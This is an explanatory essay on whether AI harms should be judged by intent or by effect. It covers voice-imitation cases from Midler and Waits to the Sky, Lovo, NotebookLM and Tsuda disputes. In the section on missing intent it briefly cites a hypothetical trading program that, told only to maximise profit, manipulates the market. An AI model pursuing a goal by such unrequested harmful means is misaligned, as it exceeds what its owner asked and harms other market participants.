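# Judging AI harm by intent or by effect when developers cannot explain their systems

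## What is the difference between judging by intent and judging by effect?

Courts use two broad kinds of standards to decide whether someone is liable for harm they caused. Under intent-based standards, the claimant (the person who sues) has to prove that the defendant meant the harm, knew it would happen, or saw the danger and went ahead anyway. Under intent-free standards, the claimant can win without proving anything about the defendant's state of mind, and the case depends on how carefully the defendant behaved or how that behaviour affected other people.

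Both ways of judging are old, and most areas of law mix them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the choice between them harder, because an AI system's output can injure someone even though nobody chose it, and the company that built the system may be unable to explain it.

### The ladder of standards

Lawyers often picture the standards as a ladder with the most blameworthy state of mind at the top. The usual definitions come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template criminal statute for state legislatures to adapt. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, published it in 1962. Suppose a man sprays weedkiller in his garden and his neighbour's roses die.

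1. Purpose. He wants the roses dead and sprays them over the fence. Killing them is, in the Code's phrase, his "conscious object".
2. Knowledge. He only wants to clear his own path, but a steady wind is blowing towards the roses and he is aware that they are "practically certain" to die. He would be glad if they survived. He sprays.
3. Recklessness. The wind is gusty. It occurs to him that the spray may drift, and he carries on, so that he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk".
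4. Negligence. Drift never crosses his mind. It would have crossed the mind of any sensible gardener, who would have checked the wind first.
5. Strict liability. He waits for a still morning, fits a shield to the nozzle and follows the label. A freak gust carries the spray over the fence, and he pays for the roses anyway.

The harm to the roses is the same in all five cases. A rule that requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness is intent-based because each describes the man's state of mind, while negligence and strict liability are intent-free. Under the Code, proof of a higher level always satisfies a lower one, so a prosecutor who must prove recklessness can do so by proving purpose. If a criminal statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. The Code reserves strict liability, which it calls "absolute liability", for minor violations and for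 offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

Civil law has fewer levels of fault, and they are less strictly defined. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Tort Law* divides torts, the wrongs for which an injured person can sue for compensation, into intentional, negligent and strict-liability ones. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) notes that intent in tort law includes knowledge as well as purpose, so a defendant who is substantially certain of a result has intended it. Recklessness falls somewhere between intent and negligence, and *The Wreckage of Recklessness* (Rapp) counts it among the oldest and most poorly understood ideas in Anglo-American tort law. Negligence is easier to prove in a civil suit than under the Code, because a civil claimant ordinarily needs to show only that the defendant took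 less than reasonable care, while the Code requires a "gross deviation" from it.

Nobody can see a state of mind, so courts infer it. Bathaee lists the usual evidence as cross-examination, e-mails, letters and memos, along with rules of thumb about how people behave. The owner of the roses might have a gloating text message, or a witness who saw the man hold up a wet finger to test the wind, which would rule out mere negligence.

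Legislators and judges have reasons to accept this difficulty. Intent requirements are most common where the penalties are heaviest, above all in criminal law. They also protect people who might otherwise keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, quote Justice Elena Kagan in *Counterman v. Colorado*, a US Supreme Court case about online threats. She wrote that speakers who are unsure where the legal line runs will censor themselves, and that a state-of-mind requirement gives them room, though it also lets some real threats go unpunished. The Court held that recklessness was enough. Ayres and Balkin think this reasoning doesn't apply when the speaker is a program, and would hold AI to objective standards of conduct.

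### Three points at which intent can matter

Whether a law requires intent often has no single answer, because judges can consider state of mind at three different points in a case.

Courts can consider intent at the threshold, when they decide whether there is a wrong at all. In US libel law, a public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without that proof the claim fails, even if the falsehood wrecked the claimant's career. Bathaee calls this kind of requirement "gatekeeping intent". His main example comes from constitutional law, where someone who shows that a neutral-looking law burdens one group more than others must also prove that the government meant to discriminate.

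Intent can also be part of the harm itself. On a commodities exchange, a trader who places an order only to push the price, planning to cancel it once the price moves, is spoofing, a form of market manipulation. Without that plan, the cancelled order would be routine and wrong nobody. By contrast, probable confusion among buyers, a harm in trademark law, can exist whatever the seller intended.

Intent can also affect the remedy. The man with the weedkiller might owe the price of the roses whatever his state of mind, and punitive damages only if he meant to kill them. Copyright law is similar. As Ayres and Balkin explain, a copyright owner can establish infringement without proving intent, but the court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. Intent can matter to liability too, since someone who copied nothing may be liable for deliberately encouraging others to copy.

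### Careless conduct and effects on other people

Once intent drops out of a rule, the claimant still has to prove something, and there are two quite different candidates.

Negligence depends on how the defendant behaved. The owner of the roses has to establish what the wind was doing during the spraying, what the label advised and what a careful gardener would have done. The equivalent inquiry against an AI developer is large. Ayres and Balkin, who favour this approach for libel by chatbot, would have designers take reasonable care in choosing training material, build filters that catch harmful output, test the system thoroughly and keep updating it. A claimant who alleges a failure in any of these needs to know what the company did, and the company holds most of that evidence.

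An effect-based standard judges conduct by what it did, or was likely to do, to other people. For example, a local rule might ban any spraying that is likely to reach the garden next door. The neighbour could win by showing, with evidence from their own garden, that the spray drifted over, even if no plants have died yet. A shield on the nozzle would be no defence if the spray was likely to get past it. Such rules overlap with strict liability, but strict liability means that reasonable care is no excuse, while "effect-based" describes what the claimant has to prove.

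Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many tort scholars now think the opacity of AI decisions will ordinarily make it infeasible to prove negligence or a product defect. If they are right, a claimant who doesn't have to prove intent could still be unable to prove their claim. Geistfeld doubts the scholars' proposed remedy, strict liability for commercial distributors, because he thinks they overlook its effect on the cost of insurance.

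Whether they are right depends partly on how specifically a harm must be foreseeable. Negligence depends on whether a person should have foreseen a risk, and Bathaee argues that the creators of an opaque system cannot foresee what it will do. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, answers that this overstates the unpredictability of existing systems, since the type of output is generally foreseeable even if the particular output is not. Herbosch seems to be right about the most common harms. Developers know that chatbots sometimes make up accusations, even if they could not have predicted that one would accuse a particular accountant of fraud.

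### Two ways for the reasons to go missing

When people ask why an AI product did something harmful, they may be asking about the model or about the people who made it. Either question can lack an answer, for separate reasons.

Model opacity means that no one, including the developer, can reliably say why a model produced an output. Suppose a letting agency uses a model to score applicants for flats, and a nurse with steady pay and clean references gets one of the lowest scores. The developer kept excellent notes on how it built the product, and its engineers can rerun her application and get the same score, but they cannot tell her which of the two hundred details on her form lowered it.

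Some AI systems are more opaque than others. Bathaee separates "strong" black boxes, whose workings nobody can recover even afterwards, from "weak" ones, which engineers can probe to get a rough ranking of the factors that mattered. Herbosch adds that an explanation good enough for one audience may be useless to another. A ranking of factors might satisfy the letting agency but be of little use to the nurse's lawyer.

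A developer record is missing when no documents show why the people who built a system made a given choice. For example, a small firm might have an app that reads recipes aloud. Two years ago, someone on the team picked the app's voice from forty candidates, and listeners now mistake it for a well-known radio presenter. There was a reason for the choice, perhaps that the voice was clear or that someone was a fan of the presenter. But the team settled the matter over lunch, nobody wrote anything down, and the manager who made the final decision has left.

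Better tools for inspecting models might one day help the nurse, but they would not help the presenter, who lacks a record of a conversation. Real disputes can easily involve both gaps, for instance when the firm cannot explain why it chose its training recordings and nobody can explain how those recordings shaped the voice.

### Who can be the defendant

Three kinds of people or companies are involved in an AI output. The developer builds or substantially changes the system. The deployer puts it to use, as the letting agency does. The user types the request and decides what to do with the answer. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate (text on Congress.wiki), defines developer and deployer in much the same way, and it also treats a developer that operates its own system as a deployer.

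The roles can be divided further, or one person can hold more than one. Ayres and Balkin describe a chain in which one company trains a general model, a second adapts it and a third sells access. In one of Herbosch's examples, a doctor relies on a developer's tool to read scans, and the injured person is a patient who may not know the tool exists. In another, a client replaces a lawyer with an AI tool and is harmed by its mistakes, so the deployer and the victim are the same person.

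The model itself is not on the list because courts treat AI systems as tools. A defendant must have legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties, which human beings and corporations have. Herbosch points out that extending personhood to software would require someone to define the system's legal capacity, give it an estate from which to pay, and appoint humans to represent it. At least four US states explicitly prohibit AI personhood, according to *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), and the essay *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* lists Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee as the four that have passed bills of this kind.

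Companies have still tried to blame their AI systems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI defences, describes one attempt. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight for his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02.

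California's legislature passed the bill, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still contest causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others.

A Delaware proposal for AI-run companies may complicate matters. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes it as giving an AI agent a legal entity that could sign contracts, own property and be sued. A claimant would then be suing a company with assets but no human manager. As of November this was still only a proposal, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

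### When a claim requires intent and there is none to find

California's statute removes a defense, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that claimants must still establish every element of their claims. If one element is a state of mind, the claimant has to show that the user, or someone who worked for the developer or the deployer, had it.

Bathaee shows how the search for intent can fail, using the example of a trading program whose owner tells it only to maximise profit. The program may reach that goal by manipulating the market. The owner never asked for manipulation and may not know it happened, and a regulator who later examines the program may learn nothing from its inner workings. Early lawsuits over high-frequency trading, which uses much simpler programs that follow fixed rules at great speed, had already largely failed, and judges threw some of them out before the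 claimants could gather evidence. In one commodities case, the claimant had to allege that the defendant had a "conscious object of influencing prices", the highest level of intent. Alleging that the defendant knew its trades might move prices was not enough.

The radio presenter would fare no better. Suppose nearly everyone who hears the recipe app thinks the voice is hers, she has lost advertising work because of it, and the firm admits both facts. If she sues under a rule that requires proof that the firm meant to imitate her, she needs evidence of what somebody was thinking two years ago, and there is none. She loses, however clear the harm. She would also lose if the firm had set out to copy her and taken care to write nothing down.

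## Did the sound-alike singer cases depend on deliberate imitation?

The radio presenter's lawyer would probably start with two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. In each, an advertiser hired one singer to sound like another, and the imitated singer won. Both decisions rest on the right of publicity, which *Trademark Law* (Beebe, 2016) describes as protection for a person's identity against unauthorised commercial exploitation. But the advertisers had copied on purpose, and witnesses could testify to it. The presenter needs to know whether the singers had to prove that the copying was deliberate.

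### Bette Midler and Ford

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, made nineteen television commercials around hit songs of the 1970s to remind young professionals of their college days. The agency wanted the original singers but used imitators in the ten cases where it couldn't get them. Judge Noonan (1988), in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, describes how it came to replace Bette Midler. The agency sold the idea to Ford by playing her 1973 recording of "Do You Want To Dance", then telephoned her manager. When he learned that the job was a commercial, he answered, "We are not interested."

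The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years. Its staff played her Midler's record and told her to "sound as much as possible like the Bette Midler record", leaving out a few "aahs" that didn't suit a commercial. Friends who heard the commercial told Hedwig they thought it was Midler.

Existing law gave Midler little support. Ford had a licence for the song, and copyright law lets performers imitate a recording exactly. Nancy Sinatra had already lost a suit over a Goodyear campaign in which the same agency used her hit "These Boots Are Made For Walkin'". Section 3344 of California's Civil Code gives people a claim against anyone who knowingly uses their voice to advertise, but the voice in the Ford commercial was Hedwig's. The trial judge compared the defendants to "the average thief" but ruled for them without a trial.

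The Ninth Circuit reversed. It relied on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, and on its 1974 decision about a cigarette commercial that showed the racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher in his car. His features were not visible and the advertiser had changed the car's number, but some viewers recognised the markings and thought he was endorsing the brand. The court had decided that California protects a person's identity even when the face is hidden. Judge Noonan reasoned that a voice is more personal than a car's markings and sent Midler's case back for trial, where a jury awarded her $400,000.

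### What "deliberately" does in the Midler formula

Noonan held only that sellers commit a tort when a professional singer's distinctive voice is "widely known and is deliberately imitated in order to sell a product". He declined to say that every imitation of a voice in advertising is wrongful.

That sentence gives conditions that are enough for liability, including deliberate imitation, but leaves open whether a claimant could win without one of them. The court also had no reason to consider an accidental resemblance, given the agency's instructions to Hedwig.

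Noonan also seems to have treated the defendants' purpose as evidence that Midler's voice had value. He asked why they had approached her, and then hired someone to copy her, if her voice was of no value to them. He put the voice's value at what the market would have paid her to sing, which would be the same if the agency had never heard of her.

On the other side, Noonan described the wrong as appropriation, which sounds deliberate. He wrote that the defendants "sought" an attribute of Midler's identity and used an imitation to give the impression that she was singing. A company that happens to use a similar voice has not sought anything of hers. But Noonan also classed the right as a kind of property, which weakens this argument, because someone who takes another person's umbrella, honestly believing it to be their own, can be liable for taking it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because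 the voice in the Ford commercial was Hedwig's own, and using it took Midler's identity at least partly because Hedwig was copying her.

So *Midler* can support either reading, and I would not expect a careful judge to treat the word alone as settling the matter.

### Tom Waits and his two claims

Three months after that ruling, another agency did much the same thing. Tracy-Locke wrote a radio commercial inspired by "Step Right Up", a 1976 Tom Waits song that makes fun of advertising, to promote Frito-Lay's SalsaRio Doritos. Waits has a raspy voice and was well known for refusing to do commercials. Judge Boochever (1992), in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc*, describes how the agency auditioned Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent ten years perfecting his Waits impression. The musical director told Carter not to expect the job, since a voice that close to Waits's could cause legal trouble.

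Carter got the job. At the recording session the executive producer, David Brenner, tried to make him tone the impression down, but nobody liked the result, so Brenner recorded a backup version with another singer. On the day of release Robert Grossman, the executive in charge of the account, spent ten minutes on the phone with a lawyer. He asked about capturing the feeling of Waits's music but did not mention that the singer sounded like Waits. He then offered Frito-Lay both versions, recommended Carter's, and promised that the agency would cover the cost of any lawsuit. Frito-Lay chose Carter's, and more than 250 stations broadcast it. Waits heard it while a guest on a Los Angeles radio programme.

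He sued on two grounds, and the jury had to consider them separately.

Waits's first claim was voice misappropriation, the tort from *Midler*. The trial judge told the jurors to decide whether Waits's voice was distinctive, whether it was widely known, and whether the defendants had deliberately imitated it. He added that people who knew the voice must have believed that Waits was singing, and that "it is not enough that they were reminded of plaintiff". The second claim was false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. For this claim, the jurors had to decide whether ordinary consumers would be confused about whether Waits sang on the commercial and endorsed the chips. Waits did not have to prove that the defendants intended to imitate him, but the jurors could consider intent as evidence of confusion, along with the distinctiveness of his voice and style and the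 testimony of witnesses who had been fooled.

Waits won on both claims. For voice misappropriation, the jury awarded him $100,000 for the market value of his services, $200,000 for distress and $75,000 for damage to his reputation and future earning power. It awarded another $100,000 for false endorsement, but the Ninth Circuit cancelled that award because it paid him twice for the same services.

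The jury also awarded $2 million in punitive damages, $1.5 million of it against the agency. Under California law, Waits had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendants acted with oppression, fraud or malice, and malice includes "willful and conscious disregard" of someone's rights. The defendants argued that *Midler* was too new and too vague for them to have known his rights. Boochever answered that the agency's staff knew the decision well enough to warn Frito-Lay about it, and that the promise to cover a lawsuit showed a calculated risk. The finding of malice also justified making the defendants pay Waits's legal fees.

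Punitive damages made up about 84 per cent of the $2,375,000 that survived the appeal. If Waits had proved consumer confusion but not deliberate imitation, he would have lost the voice claim and the punitive damages with it. Under the jury instructions, he could still have won $100,000 for false endorsement.

*Waits* is better authority than *Midler* for treating deliberate imitation as an element of the tort, since the jury had to find it and Boochever listed it among the elements. The parties also disputed it, as the defendants admitted copying Waits's style and denied copying his voice. But neither side had reason to challenge the requirement, because it helped the defendants and Waits had won despite it.

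### Vanna White and the robot

A week before the *Waits* decision, a different Ninth Circuit panel described the right of publicity without mentioning deliberate conduct. The case concerned a Samsung advertisement for video recorders, which showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside the game board from the television show *Wheel of Fortune*. The caption read "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Vanna White, the show's hostess, had not agreed to the advertisement or been paid for it.

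White lost under section 3344 because a robot with mechanical features was not her "likeness", but her common-law claim survived. In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* (1992), Judge Goodwin wrote that "it is not important how the defendant has appropriated the plaintiff's identity", only whether it has. He thought a list of nine forbidden methods would just challenge a clever advertiser to find a tenth. White's false endorsement claim also survived, and a jury later awarded her more than $400,000.

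White v. Samsung widened the right of publicity from voices to anything that calls a celebrity to mind. It didn't decide whether someone can violate that right by accident. Samsung's ad agency had deliberately chosen the robot's costume to resemble White's, and the defendants called it the "Vanna White" ad. Judge Goodwin relied on that name when he concluded whom the ad was meant to depict.

The main objection came from Judge Alex Kozinski, after the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case. Kozinski (1993), dissenting in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*, complained that "it's now a tort for advertisers to remind the public of a celebrity". He pointed out that the ad evoked White mostly through the game board, and that a monkey in a wig would have evoked her just as well in the same place. He feared for parody, which depends on evoking people, and for free speech more generally.

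Kozinski also assumed that an unintentional appropriation counts. Under the majority's approach, he wrote, an advertiser in Florida might have to pay because a character in its commercial reminded people in Reno of their local news anchor, "somebody the advertiser has never heard of". If reminding people is enough and intent is unnecessary, almost any advertisement could infringe somebody's rights. Requiring intent would solve the problem, but so would the instruction in *Waits* that listeners must actually believe the celebrity took part, since hardly anyone in Reno would believe that their news anchor had acted in the Florida commercial. Boochever, however, expressed no opinion on whether that instruction was correct.

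### When the use is a mistake

California's courts had already compared the statute with the common law. In April 1982 the *National Enquirer* put Clint Eastwood on its cover with a story about a love triangle, and advertised the issue on television. Eastwood sued over the use of his name and picture, saying the story was false. In *Eastwood v. Superior Court*, Judge Thompson (1983) listed four things that a common-law claimant can allege, none of which concerns the defendant's state of mind: that the defendant used the claimant's identity, that it appropriated their name or likeness to its own advantage, that they did not consent, and that they were injured.

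A claimant who sues under section 3344 must also allege that the use was knowing. By contrast, Thompson noted in a footnote that at common law "mistake and inadvertence are not a defense against commercial appropriation". The California Court of Appeal repeated the rule in a footnote in *Polydoros v. Twentieth Century Fox* (1997), as reproduced by Alexi, a legal research company.

A claimant might therefore lose under the statute and win at common law on the same facts. Eastwood could not benefit fully from this difference because the *Enquirer*'s story concerned a matter of public interest. Thompson held that the constitutional protection for the press required Eastwood to allege actual malice, as a public figure must in a libel suit, and allowed him to add that allegation. So in cases about news, the common-law claim depends on intent, though it ordinarily does not.

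The footnote relies on an earlier case about Joseph Fairfield, a lawyer who had bought a photocopying machine, found it unsatisfactory and got his money back. According to a later ruling in the same dispute, the California Court of Appeal's *Fairfield v. American Photocopy Equipment Co* (1958), the manufacturer then listed him in a circular as one of the "thousands of leading law firms" using its machine, and his colleagues teased him about how much he charged for endorsements. A company could easily make such a mistake with an old customer list, but the mistake would be about whether Fairfield still used the machine or had agreed to appear. The advertisement was plainly about him because it printed his name.

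### A resemblance that nobody sought

The firm with the recipe app may have made a different kind of mistake, or none. It may have picked a clear, pleasant voice without thinking of the presenter, or without knowing that she existed. She would lose under section 3344 even if she could prove what the firm knew, because the voice, like Hedwig's, belongs to somebody else. She would also lose under the *Midler* tort if it requires deliberate imitation.

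Her best common-law argument would combine the mistake rule from the state cases with the voice protection from the federal ones. The state courts that rejected mistake as a defence were deciding cases about names and likenesses, while the federal judges who extended the right to imitated voices were deciding cases about deliberate imitation. Judge Alarcón, who dissented in *White*, might have rejected the voice protection, because he could find no California decision that protected identity beyond name and likeness.

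Even a judge who accepted the combination would have to decide whether the firm had used her identity. The firm could say that it used another person's voice and that the resemblance to hers is a coincidence. She could reply that listeners trust the app because they think it is her, so the firm is profiting from her reputation whether it wanted to or not. *Motschenbacher* supports her a little, because the court looked at what viewers inferred from the car, but that car really was the plaintiff's.

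False endorsement would be a more straightforward claim for her. She would have to show that ordinary users were likely to think she had approved the app, and the firm's motive would be one of several factors that courts weigh. But the advertisers in *Waits* and *White* had set out to evoke a particular person, so neither decision shows how a claim would fare without evidence of intent. The disputes over OpenAI's "Sky" voice and *Greene v. Google* have since raised that question about AI products.

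The firm's ignorance may not last, either. The presenter might write to complain and enclose messages from confused listeners. If the firm then kept the voice because changing it would be expensive, its position would be closer to Frito-Lay's, since it would have gone ahead despite a warning, and she would have a much better argument for punitive damages. But she would still have to establish liability first, and it is unclear whether keeping a voice after learning whom it resembles counts as deliberately imitating her.

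## What have courts required when the imitation is an AI voice?

Judges in New York, California and Tokyo have accepted that an AI-generated voice can violate the rights of the person it resembles. None of them has had to decide whether a company is liable for a resemblance that nobody intended. The claimants alleged deliberate copying, and the rulings did not settle what the people behind the voices intended. The dispute most similar to the radio presenter's ended without a ruling.

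### Scarlett Johansson and "Sky"

In September 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT five speaking voices, including one called Sky. On 13 May 2024 the company demonstrated a much quicker conversational model using that voice. Many listeners thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted only the word "her" that day.

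A week later Johansson said publicly that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and she had declined. Two days before the demonstration, he asked her through her agent to reconsider, but OpenAI went ahead before they had talked. Her lawyers then sent two letters asking how OpenAI had made the voice, and OpenAI took Sky down.

OpenAI replied that Sky was another actress speaking in her natural voice. It said it put out a casting call in May 2023, received more than 400 submissions and recorded the five chosen actors that summer, before Altman first approached Johansson. *The Washington Post* looked into the casting and reported that OpenAI had not asked for a Johansson sound-alike.

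Lawyers who commented on the dispute compared it with *Midler*, which made OpenAI's intentions important because Noonan's formula covers sellers who deliberately imitate a voice. In both cases, a company wanted a famous woman's voice, she refused, and the product sounded like her anyway. But Ford's agency hired Hedwig because Midler had refused, and told her to copy the record. If OpenAI's dates are right, it had already recorded Sky's voice actress when Johansson turned it down, so the actress could not have been a substitute for Johansson.

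Altman's post complicates this defence. It cannot prove that anybody imitated Johansson in the summer of 2023, but it may suggest that by May 2024 he was glad of the resemblance and willing to use it to promote the product. A judge who required deliberate imitation would look mainly at the casting and recording sessions, while one who required deliberate exploitation would look at the launch. In a false endorsement claim, the post would also matter because it gave the public grounds to think Johansson was involved, whatever Altman meant by it.

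The episode also illustrates the best argument for keeping an intent requirement. On OpenAI's account, the woman behind Sky had only spoken in her normal voice, and the company still dropped it. If resemblance alone were enough for liability, performers who happen to sound like a star could struggle to find work, and the star would in effect control their voices too.

### The actors who recorded for Lovo

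Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, had a simpler complaint because they had made the recordings themselves. Clients on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers, had paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400 to read scripts, and had assured them that the recordings were for limited purposes such as research. In 2023 the two actors heard a chatbot answering questions in what sounded like Lehrman's voice on a podcast about AI and Hollywood. They sued Lovo, a California company that sells text-to-speech software, alleging that the clients had worked for Lovo and that the company had cloned both actors' voices and sold the clones under invented names.

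In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan granted Lovo's motion to dismiss the Lanham Act claims in *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the kind of federal claims that had helped Tom Waits. Oetken reasoned that the actors' voices were the service they sold, not a sign to the public of who stood behind a product. Listeners could recognize Waits by his voice, but few people who heard Lehrman read an advertisement would have known his name. False endorsement doesn't require intent, but it seems to require something close to fame, and most people whose voices a company might clone are not famous.

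Oetken also dismissed most of the copyright claims, because copyright protects a particular recording but not the voice itself. He let a claim about the use of Sage's actual recordings proceed, along with the claims for breach of contract and those under New York's consumer protection statutes and Civil Rights Law.

None of these surviving claims requires the actors to prove a guilty state of mind. A company that breaks a contract is liable whatever its motive, and copyright infringement requires no intent. Under the consumer protection statutes, a claimant has to show a materially misleading practice but not a plan to deceive. Sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law prohibit using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Knowledge matters only afterwards, when a jury may add exemplary damages to punish a defendant who knowingly used the voice.

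The ruling may help the presenter less than it seems to, because Lovo's position differed from that of the firm with the recipe app. The actors said that Lovo had fed their own recordings into its software, which left little room to argue that the likeness was a coincidence. The ruling does not settle what "voice" covers when a company records one person and the public thinks it is hearing another.

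### David Greene and the podcast host

*Greene v. Google* raises that problem. David Greene presented *Morning Edition*, a news programme on the American broadcaster NPR, for nearly a decade. Google's NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a chatty podcast with two AI hosts, and journalists and users began telling Greene that the male host was him. A reviewer at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, wrote that the voice "sounded eerily like" Greene. Google says the voice belongs to a professional actor it paid.

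Boies Schiller Flexner's *Complaint* (2026), which Greene's lawyers filed in a California state court in January, describes Google's conduct as "intentional and knowing". The lawyers have no equivalent of the instruction to Hedwig, so they infer intent from the result. They argue that Greene had been on the radio for so long, and the voice is so close to his, that the likeness "cannot be coincidental or accidental". They also rely on a voice-comparison analysis. They argue that Google must have known of his rights because it is one of the largest companies in AI.

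The resemblance is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems, because public radio presenters share a manner, and a company that wanted a relaxed, explanatory podcast host would probably audition actors who could do it. One of the reviews that Greene's lawyers quote compares the AI hosts to "your typical NPR explainer", which describes the genre more than it describes Greene. Vondran Legal, a law firm that has written about the case, expects a central question to be whether the voice is a generic synthetic one or an imitation of an identifiable person.

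His lawyers allege that Google trained its software on his recordings, but they also allege that it made the host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used". His four claims depend to different degrees on what Google intended.

- Section 3344 of the Civil Code requires a knowing use, as it did for Midler.
- The common-law right of publicity has no such requirement in the list that Thompson gave in *Eastwood*, though Greene's lawyers plead intentional appropriation anyway.
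- The unfair competition claim turns partly on whether Google's statements were likely to mislead reasonable consumers.
- The unjust enrichment claim asks whether Google is keeping a benefit that it ought to give back.

The third claim seems to apply an effect-based standard, but the facts it alleges involve intent. According to the complaint, Google misled consumers by failing to disclose that it had "engineered" the host's voice to imitate Greene's. If an actor simply talked in his own voice, Google had no engineering to disclose, and Greene would need to point to a different omission, such as Google's failure to tell listeners that he had no part in the product.

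Google moved the case to federal court in March, arguing that it was really about copied recordings, because federal copyright law displaces state claims of that kind. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed and sent the case back to state court in July. His *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) held that Greene's claims are about what NotebookLM produces and that any copying was only a way of producing it. Google also argued that the case was nothing like *Midler*, where a human did the mimicry. Breyer answered that *Midler* rests on "voice imitation generally, rather than imitation by human actors".

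This helps claimants who cannot see inside a model. Greene can bring his publicity claims without first showing which recordings Google used, and the presenter could do the same. But Breyer decided only which court should hear the case. He did not say whether an imitation must be deliberate, and he did not rule on Google's motion to dismiss.

Greene's success in staying in state court may also weaken his case. He stayed there because his claims rest on imitation, but Midler lost her claim under section 3344 because Ford had used Hedwig's imitation instead of Midler's own voice. If Google proves that it used an actor, it can make the same argument against Greene. He could reply that software trained on his recordings reproduces his own voice in a way that Hedwig never could reproduce Midler's, but then the training data would matter again.

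In October a California judge overruled Google's demurrer (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). A demurrer is an argument that the claimant would have no case even if everything in the complaint were true. Greene's complaint alleges knowledge and intent throughout, so the judge did not have to decide whether Greene could win without them. A court may have to decide that once Google produces its casting records. If the records show that nobody mentioned Greene, a court will face the problem that Johansson's dispute left unresolved.

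### Kenjiro Tsuda and the purpose test in Japan

Kenjiro Tsuda, a Japanese voice actor with a well-known baritone, sued TikTok in November 2025 over an anonymous account with more than 180 videos of trivia and urban legends, narrated in a voice very like his. The account earned roughly $3,000 to $4,700 a month, according to *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed* (Amber V, 2026). TikTok called the narrator a "generic male voice" and pointed to the uploader's explanation that the AI had learned from a friend's voice.

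On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court dismissed Tsuda's demand that TikTok delete the videos, because the account had already closed. The presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, nonetheless recognised a right in one's voice, which no Japanese court had done before. She called the voice "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait" (Yamaguchi, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, Associated Press). Takahashi said that unauthorised use infringes publicity rights when there is an "obvious intention" to exploit the voice's commercial appeal. The court did not decide whether the account had infringed Tsuda's rights (*Your voice is not a genre*, The Tokyo Ticker, 2026).

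The emphasis on intention comes from an older test. In 2012 Japan's Supreme Court ruled against Pink Lady, a 1970s singing duo whose dance routines had become popular again as a way to lose weight. A women's magazine had illustrated an article about the trend with 14 old photographs of the pair, without asking them. In the translation published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the court held that such a use is unlawful if its "sole purpose" is to exploit a person's power to attract customers. Its examples were selling the portrait itself, putting it on goods to distinguish them from others, and using it in advertising.

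The justices inferred the magazine's purpose from the photographs, which were small, black and white and confined to three of about 200 pages. They concluded that the editors had used the pictures to jog readers' memories and support the article. Justice Kanetsuki added in a concurring opinion that courts should not read "sole" too strictly, and that an article would not protect a publisher if it was only a pretext for a large photograph.

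Inferring purpose from the finished product makes the test much easier to apply when a developer has kept no records. A claimant can point to how the company presented the voice and what it sold with it. In Tsuda's case, the account was called "Nanami", the name of his character. Even if the uploader had trained the software on a friend, that name suggests a plan to draw in Tsuda's fans.

The test is less useful when the product gives no such clue, as with the recipe app, which has no character name or catchphrase. A magazine that prints a photograph of Pink Lady knows whose photograph it is, but a firm can use a voice without knowing whom it resembles. It is hard to see how anyone could intend to exploit the appeal of a person they have never heard of.

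Guidance from Japan's Justice Ministry puts more weight on resemblance. An expert panel reported in August that an AI song can infringe a performer's rights without reproducing the voice exactly, if the characteristics of the voice and the way of singing are similar or if the post includes information that people may associate with the performer, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel OKs Protection of Right of Voice* (2026). Someone who posts out of curiosity rather than for profit can still infringe if they mean to gain followers or views and the post damages the performer's business.

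The Tokyo Ticker interprets the ruling and the guidance together as a test of whether people recognise the person and whether someone is profiting from that recognition. This is close to an effect-based standard, and Japan may be moving towards one, but it leaves out the "obvious intention" in Takahashi's formula. The outcome of a case like the presenter's would depend on whether that intention is required.

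### When the user types the name

In the disputes over Sky and NotebookLM, the company chose the voice. Suno's app makes songs from written requests, so a user can ask for one in the style of the American songwriter Jason Isbell by typing his name. Isbell and other musicians brought a proposed class action, *Lowery v. Suno*, in a federal court in Massachusetts. They rely on the right of publicity in more than a dozen states and argue that Suno lets people turn artists' names into songs, descriptions and cover art that evoke those artists.

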